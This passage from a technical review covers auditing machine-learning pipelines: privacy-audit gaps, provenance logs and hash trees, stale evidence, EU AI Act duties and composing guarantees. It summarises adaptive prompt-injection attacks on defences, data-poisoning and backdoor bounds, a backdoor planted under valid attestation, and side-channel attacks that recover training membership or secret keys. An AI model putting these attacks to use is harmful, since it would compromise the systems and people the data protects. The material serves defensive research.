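*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the gap between the proved and the measured ε can get. Its version of DP-SGD scores the records during training and drops those that look most out of place. A record's score depends on the other records only through the model, which is already private, so the proved ε stays the same. The canaries that auditors insert are usually odd records, such as mislabelled images, so the filter removes them. A broad set of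 published audits then measured an ε close to zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy. Either the filtered method leaks much less than the proved ε allows, or the audits miss some of the leakage.

The team proposes that designers aim for a low audited ε as well as a low proved one. They accept that the audited figure is not a formal guarantee, and they tested canaries designed to get past the filter. Still, a developer who adjusts the training until today's audits detect little leakage may have learned more about those audits than about how private the data is. Szyller makes a similar complaint about synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. People call it private because membership attacks on it fail, or because no artificial record is too close to a real one, but neither result limits what a better attack could find.

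Random testing gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the kind of inputs sampled. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts drawn at random from its normal traffic, and no reply contains personal data. If the true leak rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no leaks would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. As with the 30,000 filtered records in the personal-data example, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of clean trials, so showing that fewer than one prompt in a million causes a leak would take about three million clean trials.

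The limit holds only for prompts drawn the same way. The request to repeat "poem" forever, which made ChatGPT reveal personal data in 2023, would rarely appear among 1,000 ordinary prompts, but an attacker who knows about it can send it every time.

Serious attackers also adapt to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the effect of this on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. It tested seven published defences on a small language model. The best of them let few of a benchmark's fixed attacks through, but up to half of the attacks on those same defences succeeded when the attacker could watch the results and revise the hidden text.

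Privacy defences have the same weakness. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attacks that use a model's tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens, to infer what was in the training data. Random guessing ranks data from the training set above other data 50% of the time. One defence cut a simple attack to 54.8%, but an attack designed with that defence in mind reached 69.4%. An audit report that lists only failed attacks is therefore hard to interpret unless it states what the attackers knew and how many attempts they had.

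### Signed records and hash trees

Attacks reveal little about which data and code a developer used, so an auditor needs records from the pipeline to find out. The usual document is a model card, a description that the developer writes and nobody else can check.

A bill of materials is a more systematic list of what went into a model, including its datasets, base model and software libraries. It helps when someone finds a problem in one of them. In 2023, for example, a Stanford investigation found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a large public dataset. A company with a bill of materials for each of its models could check whether any had been trained on it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such a list from signed provenance, which also records how the product was made and is protected against tampering.

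Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system that collects signed provenance automatically. For each stage of the pipeline, it works like this:

1. Software on the training machine hashes every input and compares the hashes with known good values.
2. The stage runs inside a TEE.
3. The software writes a manifest, which lists the hashes of the inputs and outputs and describes the code, settings and hardware. It signs the manifest with a key generated in the TEE.
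4. The manifest includes the hash of each input's own manifest, so an auditor can follow the chain from the finished model back to the raw data.
5. The software sends the manifest to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

The log uses a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, to prevent a developer from deleting an inconvenient manifest and signing a new one. If the log holds eight manifests, the operator hashes each one, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving four hashes, then two, then a single one called the root. Changing any manifest changes the root. An auditor who has the root needs only three other hashes to confirm that manifest 5 is in the log: those for manifest 6, the pair 7 and 8, and the group 1 to 4. In a log of a million manifests, this takes 20 hashes.

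The auditor has to get the root from somewhere the operator can't rewrite, such as a public blockchain. Otherwise the operator could change a manifest, rebuild the tree and hand over a new root.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two small language models and found that it added less than 8% to training time. The auditor has to trust the log's operator and the hardware. Physical attacks are outside the threat model, so Atlas does not protect against someone who extracts a signing key with an attack like TEE.fail.

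Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, keep a log entry for each training record instead of each stage. In their system, FG-Trac, someone who took part in a brain-scan study can look up when the developer used their scan and whether it was for training or testing. They can then check the entries against a root stored on a blockchain. For a small image classifier, FG-Trac added less than 2% to the training time. For a brain-scan model, training took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long, partly because FG-Trac also estimates how much each record influenced the model.

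The classifier's log reached 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes over the data, or roughly 200 bytes each time the model used an image. At that rate, a log of VaultGemma's training would take up about 10 terabytes, which is practical to store. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the log lists which batches contained each record, and private training has to hide this information. FG-Trac also replaces each person's identifier with its plain hash, without the random string that a commitment includes. Anyone who can read the log and has a list of possible participants' identifiers could hash each one and look for matches in the log.

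A hash tree also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Chen and colleagues say that FG-Trac does not deal with operators who deliberately bypass it. So a patient who finds no entry for their scan can't be sure the developer never used it.

One way to prevent this is to have a neutral platform train the model. In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), the developer uploads data, a model and settings but can't run any code on the platform. The platform trains the model, hashes all the files and signs a bill of materials. This record-keeping took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. But the prototype handles only a few standard tasks in one software framework, and few developers of large models would accept such limits. It would also sign a bill of materials for a poisoned dataset, as long as the files were in the right format.

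Companies that build on other people's models need to check records too. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose, but have not yet tested, a gate between public model collections and a company's systems. Every claim about a model would carry the hash of the exact file it describes. If a file had no signature and came in a format that can run code while loading, the gate would quarantine it and record why.

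### Evidence that has gone stale

An honest, correctly signed result can still be out of date. Developers change their pipelines constantly, and because rerunning every check after every change is expensive, they reuse old results. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, worked out when this is safe. In their model, the result of an earlier check is valid for a new release only under six conditions:

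- Someone whom the company's policy authorises for that check signed the result.
- The rules for the check are still the same, including its list of inputs.
- The release is for the same use and setting.
- Every input on the list has the same hash as in the release.
- The result has not expired.
- The system passed the check.

One gate blocks a model's release unless the release follows the current policy and every mandatory check has a valid result. In a test, it blocked eight of nine manipulations. The nine included editing a failed privacy result after signing, having the team that built the model sign its own robustness test, and labelling a high-risk system low-risk. A gate that mainly verified signatures blocked three, and one that released the model when all the scheduled checks had passed blocked one.

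The manipulation that got past all three gates was a change to the file that defined which groups a fairness check compared. The file wasn't on the check's list of inputs, so every hash still matched.

To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public pipelines that used Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a stage only if one of its listed inputs has changed. This rule avoided 83.4% of the stage runs, but in 3.3% of the changes DVC reused the result of a stage whose code or settings had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. They examined 40 of these cases by hand and confirmed a missing input in 36. In 14 of the 40, the change had plausibly affected the result, which suggests that about 1.2% of all changes left a wrong result in place.

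Stale results were most common in evaluation, which is a problem for auditors. DVC's rule was wrong for 4.9% of the evaluation results it reused, compared with 2.8% for training. One pipeline belonged to the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, which estimates home values for property tax. In January 2024 the office changed a line in the script that measures how fair the estimates are. The script wasn't a listed input, so DVC would have kept the old fairness figures. The office added its scripts to its lists of inputs that August, and there were no stale results in the replay of the next 141 changes.

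Many public DVC projects are coursework or hobbies, so the rates in industry may be quite different. The study also has little direct evidence that the reused results were wrong. Attempts to rerun 40 of the affected stages gave a clear answer for only three, one of which had changed. Most of the others failed because of missing files, missing packages or other errors, which suggests that auditing a pipeline by rerunning it may be difficult.

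Software can write better dependency lists than people do. Automatically adding all of each stage's imported code to its list cut the share of changes with stale results from 3.3% to 0.4%, while the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%.

Random reruns can catch some of the remaining gaps. If a developer reruns a share ρ of the reused checks, and a missing input affects n releases, the chance that every rerun misses the fault is

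(1 − ρ)^n.

For ρ = 10% and 20 releases, the chance of missing the fault is 0.9^20, or 12%. This assumes that rerunning an affected check always exposes the fault. If only 35% of the changes alter the result, as in the cases examined by hand, the chance rises to 0.965^20, or 49%.

In a simulation on the real pipelines, rerunning 10% of the reused stages and repairing each fault found removed only 22% of the changes with stale results, even when every rerun of an affected stage exposed the fault, because developers kept adding new files that they forgot to list. It is therefore best to treat a discrepancy as a sign that the whole list is unreliable. It would also help if an outside auditor chose which checks to rerun, and did so only after the developer had handed over the evidence.

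### Auditing a model that nobody may see

Some audits need data that the auditor isn't allowed to see. Suppose several banks train a credit model together without showing each other their customers' records, and a customer later wants to know why the model turned her down. Multi-party computation lets several computers compute on data that none of them can read. Each bank splits its numbers into random-looking shares and sends one share to each computer. A debt of 40 might become 93 and −53. The computers work on the shares and reconstruct only the final answer.

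A bank could cheat by training on one set of records and supplying a cleaner set for the audit. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that prevents this by giving each customer a short cryptographic receipt that ties her decision to the model and its training data. If she asks for an audit a year later, the computers first check that everyone has supplied the original inputs. The protocol also identifies any participant that sabotages the audit by dropping out. Arc's method of checking the inputs was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives.

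The secrecy depends on at least one of the computers being honest, and some versions need an honest majority. The answer can also reveal private information. For example, an explanation that listed the past customers who most influenced a refusal would reveal that those people were in the data. Lycklama and colleagues therefore restrict audits to an approved set of questions about decisions the model actually made.

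A TEE can also run an auditor's test on a developer's model without revealing either to the other party. The hardware then signs the score along with the hashes of the model, the test data and the program. Laminator, a system by Duddu, Gunn and Asokan, uses TEEs to produce signed cards that describe a model's training and behaviour. For an online service, the customer also needs an attestation that the server is running a model with the same hash, because the developer could otherwise submit one model for the audit and serve another.

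### What EU law asks for

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 43 requires providers to put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it. Both duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

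These duties fall well short of the four tests. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an independent auditor, though some biometric systems and many regulated products do need an outside body. Authorities can ask for the logs, but Article 12 doesn't require hash trees or any other protection against editing. Szyller argues that if a company has to show that its system is fair, the best evidence it can offer today is that some attacks failed, and that without formal guarantees the assessment becomes box-ticking.

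Where the Act does require an outside body, how much that body can find will depend largely on its access. An auditor who can insert canaries, read the training logs and choose which checks to rerun could find errors like those Tramèr's and Agrawal's teams caught, but one who can only send prompts to the finished model would probably miss them.

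## Composability: when guarantees add up

An auditor who has confirmed one guarantee for the data and another for the training still has to work out what the two imply for the model that customers use. Composable guarantees give an answer, but the word "composable" covers four different questions:

- If a developer applies the same protection many times, how much protection is left?
- If one stage passes its output to the next, do their guarantees join up?
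- If a model needs several protections, such as privacy and robustness, can it have all of them at once?
- If a component is secure on its own, does it stay secure inside a larger system that its designer never saw?

### Secure parts, insecure whole

In the 1980s, when governments wanted computers that could handle both secret and public information, security researchers faced the question of whether a larger system built from secure parts is itself secure. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one.

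Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) give a small example in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report that McCullough co-wrote. They call a system secure if someone who sees only its public messages can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs. System A receives and sends any number of secret messages. At some point it publicly announces "stop", then "odd" or "even", depending on how many secret messages it has handled. The announcement reveals nothing about the inputs, because A can always send one more secret message and change whether the total is odd or even. System B works the same way, except that it waits for a "stop" from outside.

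Suppose A and B are now connected so that each receives the secret messages the other sends, and B receives A's "stop". Every secret message between them adds one to both totals. If A then announces "odd" and B announces "even", anyone who sees the announcements knows that at least one secret message came from outside.

A secret input just before "stop" changes what B announces. McCullough's remedy, restrictiveness, requires a public input to have the same effect whether or not a secret input came immediately before it. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) proved that systems with this property keep it when connected.

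Composability also depends on the direction in which information flows between systems. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that such secrecy properties generally survive when two systems run side by side or when one feeds the other, but often fail when the second also feeds back into the first. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that noninterference, the property that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs, is preserved when systems are composed without feedback.

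Machine-learning pipelines often contain feedback loops. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that developers collect logs and user ratings from deployed models and use them for training. A guarantee that assumes a one-way flow does not apply to a pipeline with such a loop.

### Universal composability

*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) defines security so that a protocol that meets the definition stays secure whatever other protocols run alongside it. The definition compares the protocol with an ideal process in which all participants give their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, who computes the results and returns them. For a commitment, the trusted party would store the committed value and reveal it only when its owner asked.

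The protocol is secure if, for every attacker against it, there is a simulated attacker against the ideal process that has the same effect. A program called the environment tests whether the effects are the same. It chooses the inputs, reads the outputs, and can exchange messages with the attacker at any moment. If no environment can tell the real protocol from the ideal process with more than a negligible advantage, an attacker can do no more damage in the real protocol than in the ideal process.

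Canetti proved that designers can then replace the trusted party with the protocol in any larger system, and the system will behave in essentially the same way. This holds even if any number of copies run at once and the attacker coordinates attacks on all of them.

To use the theorem, someone has to write down the ideal process. That is feasible for "run this training program on this dataset", but nobody knows how to do it for "produce a trustworthy model", a gap Papernot described in 2018. Any flaw in the ideal process, such as training on poisoned data, also carries over to the protocol.

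The definition is also hard to meet. Many older proofs let the simulated attacker rewind the other side and try again, but it cannot rewind the environment. Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that two parties cannot achieve a commitment that meets the definition without extra help, such as a random string that neither of them chose. Canetti also notes that proofs meeting the original definition of zero knowledge can lose that property when composed. A developer who plans to publish thousands of proofs should therefore check that the proof system's security definition covers many proofs running at once.

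### Repeating a private computation

Differential privacy has exact rules for repetition. If the interviewer in the coin-flip survey asks the same person the same question twice, and the person flips fresh coins each time, each "yes" multiplies an eavesdropper's odds by at most three. Two of them multiply the odds by at most nine, so a suspicion of 50% can rise to 90%. Multiplying the factors means adding the values of ε, so the total is ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9, or about 2.2. Under this rule, called basic composition, k computations on the same data, each with parameters ε and δ, have total parameters of kε and kδ.

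The basic rule is pessimistic because it assumes every output is as revealing as possible. Suppose a survey asks 100 questions about the same fact, with a coin that gives ε = 0.1 for each reply. Each reply points towards the truth with probability 52.5% and away from it with probability 47.5%, so most of the evidence cancels out. The basic rule's total of ε = 10 describes the case where all 100 replies point towards the truth, which has a probability of about one in 10^28.

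Advanced composition ignores such cases in exchange for a small additional chance of failure, δ′. The total is then

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

and the total δ is kδ + δ′. The square-root term allows for luck, and the other term allows for the slow average drift towards the truth. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10^-5.

| Steps | Basic total | Advanced total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.62 |
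| 29 | 2.90 | 2.89 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 |

For fewer than 29 steps, the basic rule gives the smaller total. Both rules are valid, so a developer can use whichever total is smaller. At 100 steps, if each step has δ = 0 and an attacker keeps false positives to 0.001%, the basic rule's total of 10 allows the attacker to identify up to 22% of members, while the other rule's total of 5.85 allows only about 0.35%. Both rules also hold if an analyst chooses each computation after seeing the earlier results, as long as the values of ε are fixed in advance. The accountants for DP-SGD compute still smaller totals because they use the exact shape of the Gaussian noise.

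Two further rules make differential privacy convenient for pipelines. Under the post-processing rule, processing a private output cannot increase ε if the processing does not use the original data again. This holds for quantisation, for example, because every set of possible quantised models corresponds to a set of original models, and the definition of differential privacy already covers all such sets. A developer can therefore quantise a private model, convert it and use it to answer any number of prompts without weakening the privacy guarantee.

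The rule no longer applies once a later stage uses the private records again. A clinic might train 20 models at ε = 1 each and then use the same patients' records to choose the best. Under basic composition, the training alone has a total ε of up to 20. That total doesn't cover the choice unless the clinic makes it with a differentially private method and adds the ε it uses.

Parallel composition covers computations on separate data. If two hospitals have no patients in common and train models at ε = 1 and ε = 2, each patient's record affects only one model, so the two models together have ε = 2 instead of 3. A patient treated at both hospitals has only the weaker guarantee of ε = 3. As in partition voting, the rule for splitting the data must assign each record based on that record alone.

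### From groups of patients to groups of poisoned records

The earlier rule of kε for a group of k records comes from changing one record at a time and applying the definition at every step. For two records, this gives

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε (e^ε · Pr[M(d″) ∈ S] + δ) + δ,

where d″ is the dataset after both changes. Continuing in the same way, a group of k records has privacy parameters of at most kε and k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.

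This group-privacy rule also limits poisoning, because the noise that hides a patient's influence on the model hides an attacker's influence too. Let S be the set of models with some flaw, such as approving a particular fraudulent loan, and let p be the chance that training on clean data produces one. If an attacker adds k poisoned records, the chance of getting a flawed model is at most

e^(kε)·p + k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.

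The table shows this limit for p = 0.1% and δ = 10^-8.

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.74% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.27% | no limit |
| 50 | 0.16% | 15% | no limit |
| 250 | 1.2% | no limit | no limit |

At ε = 2, the value Google reported for VaultGemma, the limit disappears with the fourth poisoned record. Limiting the effect of the 250 documents in Anthropic's backdoor experiment would require an ε of around 0.01, far lower than language models can achieve today. The limit is more useful for simple statistics and small models.

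Its advantage over partition voting is that it covers any definable flaw, including flaws in the whole model, whereas a voting certificate covers one prediction. However, the developer has to know p, and it is hard to measure how often clean data produces a flawed model when nobody is sure which data is clean.

### Chaining stages

Stages with different kinds of guarantee need a more general rule. Each guarantee has the form "if the assumptions hold, the result holds, except with a stated probability". The guarantees of two stages can be combined if the result of the earlier stage implies the assumptions of the later one. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993) used conditions of this type to make noninterference composable. They could require less of each component because they took into account how the components were connected.

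By the union bound, the chance that at least one stage fails is at most the sum of the stages' chances of failure. This holds even if the failures are related, which is important because the same insider might attack several stages.

The email classifier from the discussion of partition voting makes a good example. It has 250 models, each trained on its own part of 100,000 emails. For one email, "invoice" gets 150 votes and "advert" gets 70, so the label survives as long as attackers change at most 39 votes. Suppose the company wants to guarantee that label, and has these three guarantees to work with (the figures are invented):

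| Stage | Assumptions | Result | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Reviewers draw their sample at random and recognise every poisoned email | Attackers added at most 39 emails | 1% |
| Training | Attackers deleted no emails; each email's hash decides its part; training is repeatable | Each added email changes at most one vote | 0 |
| Serving | Each server runs five of the models | Attackers control at most one server, so they change at most five votes | 0.5% |

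The 1% comes from a check in which reviewers read 11,600 random emails and find no poisoned ones. If attackers had added 40 or more, the chance of finding none would be at most (1 − 40/100,000)^11,600, or just under 1%.

Each guarantee looks good enough on its own, but together they do not protect the label. Attackers who add 39 emails and take over one server can change 44 votes, and "advert" then wins by 114 to 106. The company has to allow for five votes changed through the server, so data collection must guarantee at most 34 poisoned emails. To guarantee this, the reviewers have to read about 13,200 emails. Attackers can then change at most 39 votes, so "invoice" wins by at least 111 to 109. The chance of failure is at most 1% + 0 + 0.5% = 1.5%.

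A gap remains because training assumes that attackers deleted no emails. The reviewers' sample cannot establish this, since deleted emails cannot appear in it. The company would need other evidence, such as an append-only log of every email that arrived. The combined guarantee also holds only against attackers who fit the threat models of all three stages.

The chances of failure add up in long pipelines. If each of 100 checks has a 1% chance of failing, the union bound on the chance that at least one fails is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Stricter sampling can reduce each check's chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% while only doubling the number of emails that reviewers have to read.

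This method works for guarantees that a single run either meets or breaks, such as "at most 34 poisoned emails". McLean showed that secrecy depends instead on the whole set of possible runs, so checking runs one at a time cannot establish it. For example, a system that might send the public any message, whatever the secret, reveals nothing about the secret. If an engineer removes every possible behaviour except sending the secret itself, the system reveals it completely, although it does nothing that it could not have done before. Differential privacy also depends on the whole set of possible runs, because it compares the probabilities of outputs, so it needs its own composition rules.

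### Linking proofs with commitments

Suppose a company proves that it trained a medical model exactly as agreed, then serves a cheaper model and attaches a proof to every answer. Both kinds of proof are correct, but customers still get the wrong model. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) explain in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that the proofs establish only that a properly trained model exists and that some model gave each answer.

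Commitments close the gap:

1. The developer commits to the training data and publishes the fingerprint, D.
2. The training proof shows that the agreed program, run on the data behind D, produced the weights behind a new fingerprint, W.
3. Each answer comes with a proof that the weights behind W produced it.
4. The customer checks the proofs and confirms that W is the same in both.

If the company served other weights, it would have to use a different fingerprint or find a second set of weights that fits W, which a secure commitment makes infeasible. An auditor can use the same fingerprints later. Allen and colleagues describe ZKAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can then request any calculation on the data or weights, with a proof of the result. Balan and colleagues report costs from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456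 for a thorough test of how the model would have behaved with different data.

Balan and colleagues advise against using a single proof for the whole pipeline, although it would avoid the need to link separate proofs. The company would have to prove the training again for every answer, and a proof system designed for training may be inefficient for proving answers.

Proofs from different systems can be difficult to link. The training proof might round each weight to 16 bits and the answer proof to 8, so the weights and their fingerprints would not match. The company then needs an additional proof that the 8-bit weights are correctly rounded copies of the 16-bit ones. ZKAudit avoids this because its two kinds of proof link directly.

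Fewer tools exist for the start of the pipeline. A camera can sign a photo, but the signature no longer matches after someone crops the picture. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the cropped version came from a signed original. An early system, PhotoProof, needed 306 seconds for an image of 128 by 128 pixels, and Balan and colleagues cite a later one that was about 100 times faster. At three seconds per image, a million images would still take a single machine about 35 days. Developers also filter their data, often with another AI model, and proving that they applied the filter correctly could require a separate proof for each record.

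Links can also break after release. A patient might ask a company to remove her records from a model, and the company might prove that it did. Balan and colleagues note that the system they reviewed for proving removal gives her no way to check that the company is now serving the new model. She would also have to check every later update to be sure her records had not returned.

### Folding many proofs into one

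A training run with a million steps could need a million proofs, too many to check one by one. In the system by Akgül and colleagues, each step's proof contains hashes of the training state before and after the step. The hash at the end of one step must equal the hash at the start of the next, so the developer cannot leave out a step or swap in other weights halfway through.

The developer then merges the proofs by recursion. Checking a proof is a computation, so a new proof can show that two older ones passed the check and that their hashes match. Repeating this produces one proof for each pass over the data, then a single proof for the whole run. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses the same idea within one answer, proving each layer in small pieces and merging the proofs step by step.

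Merging proofs makes checking faster, but the union bound still applies. If a cheating prover could get any one false proof accepted with probability 2^-100, the bound on the chance of getting at least one accepted in a million would be about 2^-80. That is still negligible, but designers have to allow for the increase when they choose the security level.

### Has anyone built the whole chain?

Balan and colleagues found no complete implementation in 2025, and nobody seems to have built one since. Research has concentrated on the end of the pipeline. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) counted twelve works on verifying a model's answers but only four on training and two on data and preprocessing.

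Newer systems extend individual parts of the chain. Akgül and colleagues bind the fine-tuning proof to a record of the data's sources, the code that processed it and the rules for including it. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves which dataset a language model came from, but not that the training computation was correct. zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues, certifies a model's score but does not prove the training run. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues still listed separate systems for answers, training and audits.

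Commercial use is further behind. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers. Proofs of answers may reach customers first, because the computation they require is falling fastest. Proofs for the data stage will probably take longest, because each developer prepares data differently and few researchers work on this stage.

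### Hashes for repeatable steps, attestation for training

Cesarano and Monperrus propose compositional verification, a less resource-intensive way to cover the whole pipeline. Engineers can check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, but this fails for training because reruns rarely produce identical weights, even without tampering.

Many other steps do give the same output every time, including much of the preprocessing, the conversion between file formats and the quantisation. Under the proposal, a checker would verify the pipeline like this:

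1. Run the preprocessing again on the committed raw data and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the training data.
2. Check a signed attestation that the agreed training program received data with that hash and produced weights with a second hash.
3. Quantise those weights again and compare the hash of the result with that of the released file.

The matching hashes join the stages, just as W joins the two proofs above. Only training depends on attestation, whereas Atlas relies on trusted hardware for every stage. The checker would still need access to the raw data and the weights, so a company that wants to keep these secret would have to give a trusted auditor access or use zero-knowledge proofs for those steps.

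The proposal is only a research direction so far, and the division between repeatable and unrepeatable steps is not exact. A filter that uses an AI model on GPUs may give slightly different scores on different chips, so an honest rerun can produce a different hash. But Cesarano and Monperrus are too pessimistic about training. With Verde's software library, a checker could compare hashes for training too, though training would be slower and the checker would have to rerun all of it.

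Until that is practical for large models, the combined guarantee is no stronger than the attestation. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a training cluster, plants a backdoor and still obtains a valid attestation. The amount of code makes such an attack plausible. They found that a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems relied on 11,508 further packages, with about 392 million lines of code in total. An attestation that lists the hashes of all this code shows which versions ran, but nobody has inspected every line.

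### Several protections on one model

Some protections can be combined without weakening their guarantees. A clinic can train an image classifier with DP-SGD and then use randomised smoothing to protect it against altered images, and both guarantees hold for the finished system. Smoothing doesn't use the training records, so by the post-processing rule the privacy parameter ε stays the same. The smoothing certificate is valid for any classifier, however it was trained.

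The guarantees may still weaken in practice. Privacy noise tends to make a classifier less accurate, and then fewer of the noisy copies get the winning label. If the winner's share fell from 90% to 80% and the runner-up's rose from 10% to 20%, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 would shrink from 0.64 to 0.42.

Most defences come without proofs of how they behave when combined, so researchers have to test combinations. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to do this automatically. They call defences structurally composable if the output of one can serve as the input of the next. For example, a tool that labels suspicious records needs an additional program to remove those records before training, and a tool that reports only a final score produces nothing the next defence can use. Defences are qualitatively composable if they work together without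 significantly reducing each other's performance or the model's.

Qualitative composability is based on measured performance, so it does not provide what Szyller asks for. It is also laborious to establish. Earlier studies mostly tested defences in pairs. Sharma and colleagues examined 35 defences, got 11 working in their system and tested 700 combinations. The results depended on the stage at which each defence was applied and the order of defences within a stage, so a developer who swaps two of them has to test the combination again.

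## When guarantees fail to combine

Many steps in a pipeline, unlike randomised smoothing, use the training records or change the model after testing. A guarantee that holds for one step can then be false for the whole pipeline.

### One record that removes 256 others

Developers routinely remove near-duplicates from training data. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that doing this before private training can weaken privacy. Removing duplicates would seem to add protection, because models memorise repeated records more easily and private training protects those records less well.

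The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and a popular program for removing duplicate images. The program turns each image into a list of numbers and treats two images as duplicates if their lists have a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph is in the training data. The attacker contributes 256 altered copies of it, each with a similarity of about 0.9 to the photograph but only about 0.81 to the other copies. If the photograph is absent, no two copies count as duplicates, and the deduplication filter keeps all 256. If it is present, every copy counts as a duplicate of it, and the filter removes the whole group or leaves a single image.

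One record therefore changes up to 256 others. DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide one clipped gradient of length C, but 256 similar images can shift the sum of gradients by up to 256C. The attacker also gives the copies a wrong label, which makes it easy to tell whether the finished model learned them. If the model did not learn them, the photograph was probably in the data.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 128 models and converted the attack's success into lower bounds on ε, as auditors do. The usual calculation gave ε values of 1, 1.5 and 3, but the real values were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. At a false positive rate of 1%, an ε of 1 limits an attacker to finding 2.7% of members, while an ε of 7.5 allows more than 99.9%. Counting right and wrong guesses over 128 models could not alone establish an ε above about 4, so the larger figures presumably also rest on an assumption about the shape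 of the noise.

The DP-SGD proof and code were both correct. However, the proof covers the dataset that enters training, while the person in the photograph needs a guarantee that covers the dataset the developer collected.

The developer can fix this by including the filter in the privacy analysis, which requires working out how many filtered records can change when one collected record changes. If at most k can change, group privacy gives a guarantee of kε, with a larger δ. A filter that checks each record separately, such as one that removes text in the wrong language, has k = 1, so ε stays the same. A filter that removes only exact copies and keeps one of each also has k = 1, because a new record adds at most one entry to the filtered set.

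A similarity filter has no useful bound k, since the attacker decides how many copies to plant. The developer would need a differentially private version of the filter and would have to add its ε to the ε of training. Debenedetti and colleagues list this as an open problem for filters that are hard to analyse. They still advise developers to remove duplicates, because ordinary repeated data leaks more than the filter does.

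### Leaks from filters and tokenisers

Some products block any output that matches the training data. This stops the model from reciting a document, but it also means that any text the model produces was not in the data. If the model repeatedly fails to produce an obvious continuation, the filter probably blocked it because it was in the data.

Debenedetti and colleagues used this to infer that the training data of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, ended in October 2021. In another test, they added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to a filter's list without training the model on them. They recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. Private training does not help, because the filter consults the original data again, so the post-processing rule no longer applies. One record can make an otherwise possible output impossible, which no finite ε allows.

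Tokenisers can also leak private data. Developers usually build a tokeniser's vocabulary from the most common words and word fragments in a body of text. GPT-2's vocabulary includes several Reddit usernames, and customers can reconstruct a vocabulary by sending enough queries. If a hospital built its tokeniser from patient records, an unusual name could end up in the vocabulary, and noise added later, during training, would not remove it. Building the tokeniser from public text avoids the problem.

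Other filters leak information about customers rather than about the people in the training data. To catch attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, one published defence keeps a record of every customer's images and refuses any new image that closely resembles an earlier one. Anyone can then submit an image to find out whether another customer has already sent it. In a test with 1,000 images that customers had sent and 1,000 that they had not, this method classified every image correctly. Keeping a separate record for each account would stop the leak, but the defence would then miss attackers who use several accounts.

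### Protections that cancel each other

A watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen model. In a common version, the owner adds a white patch to some training images and gives them a chosen wrong label. The model and any copies of it then tend to give patched images that same label. This watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants for a legitimate purpose.

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist manipulated inputs by including correctly labelled examples of them in its training data. According to *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024), Szyller and Asokan found in 2023 that both adversarial training and private training weaken watermarks built on backdoors.

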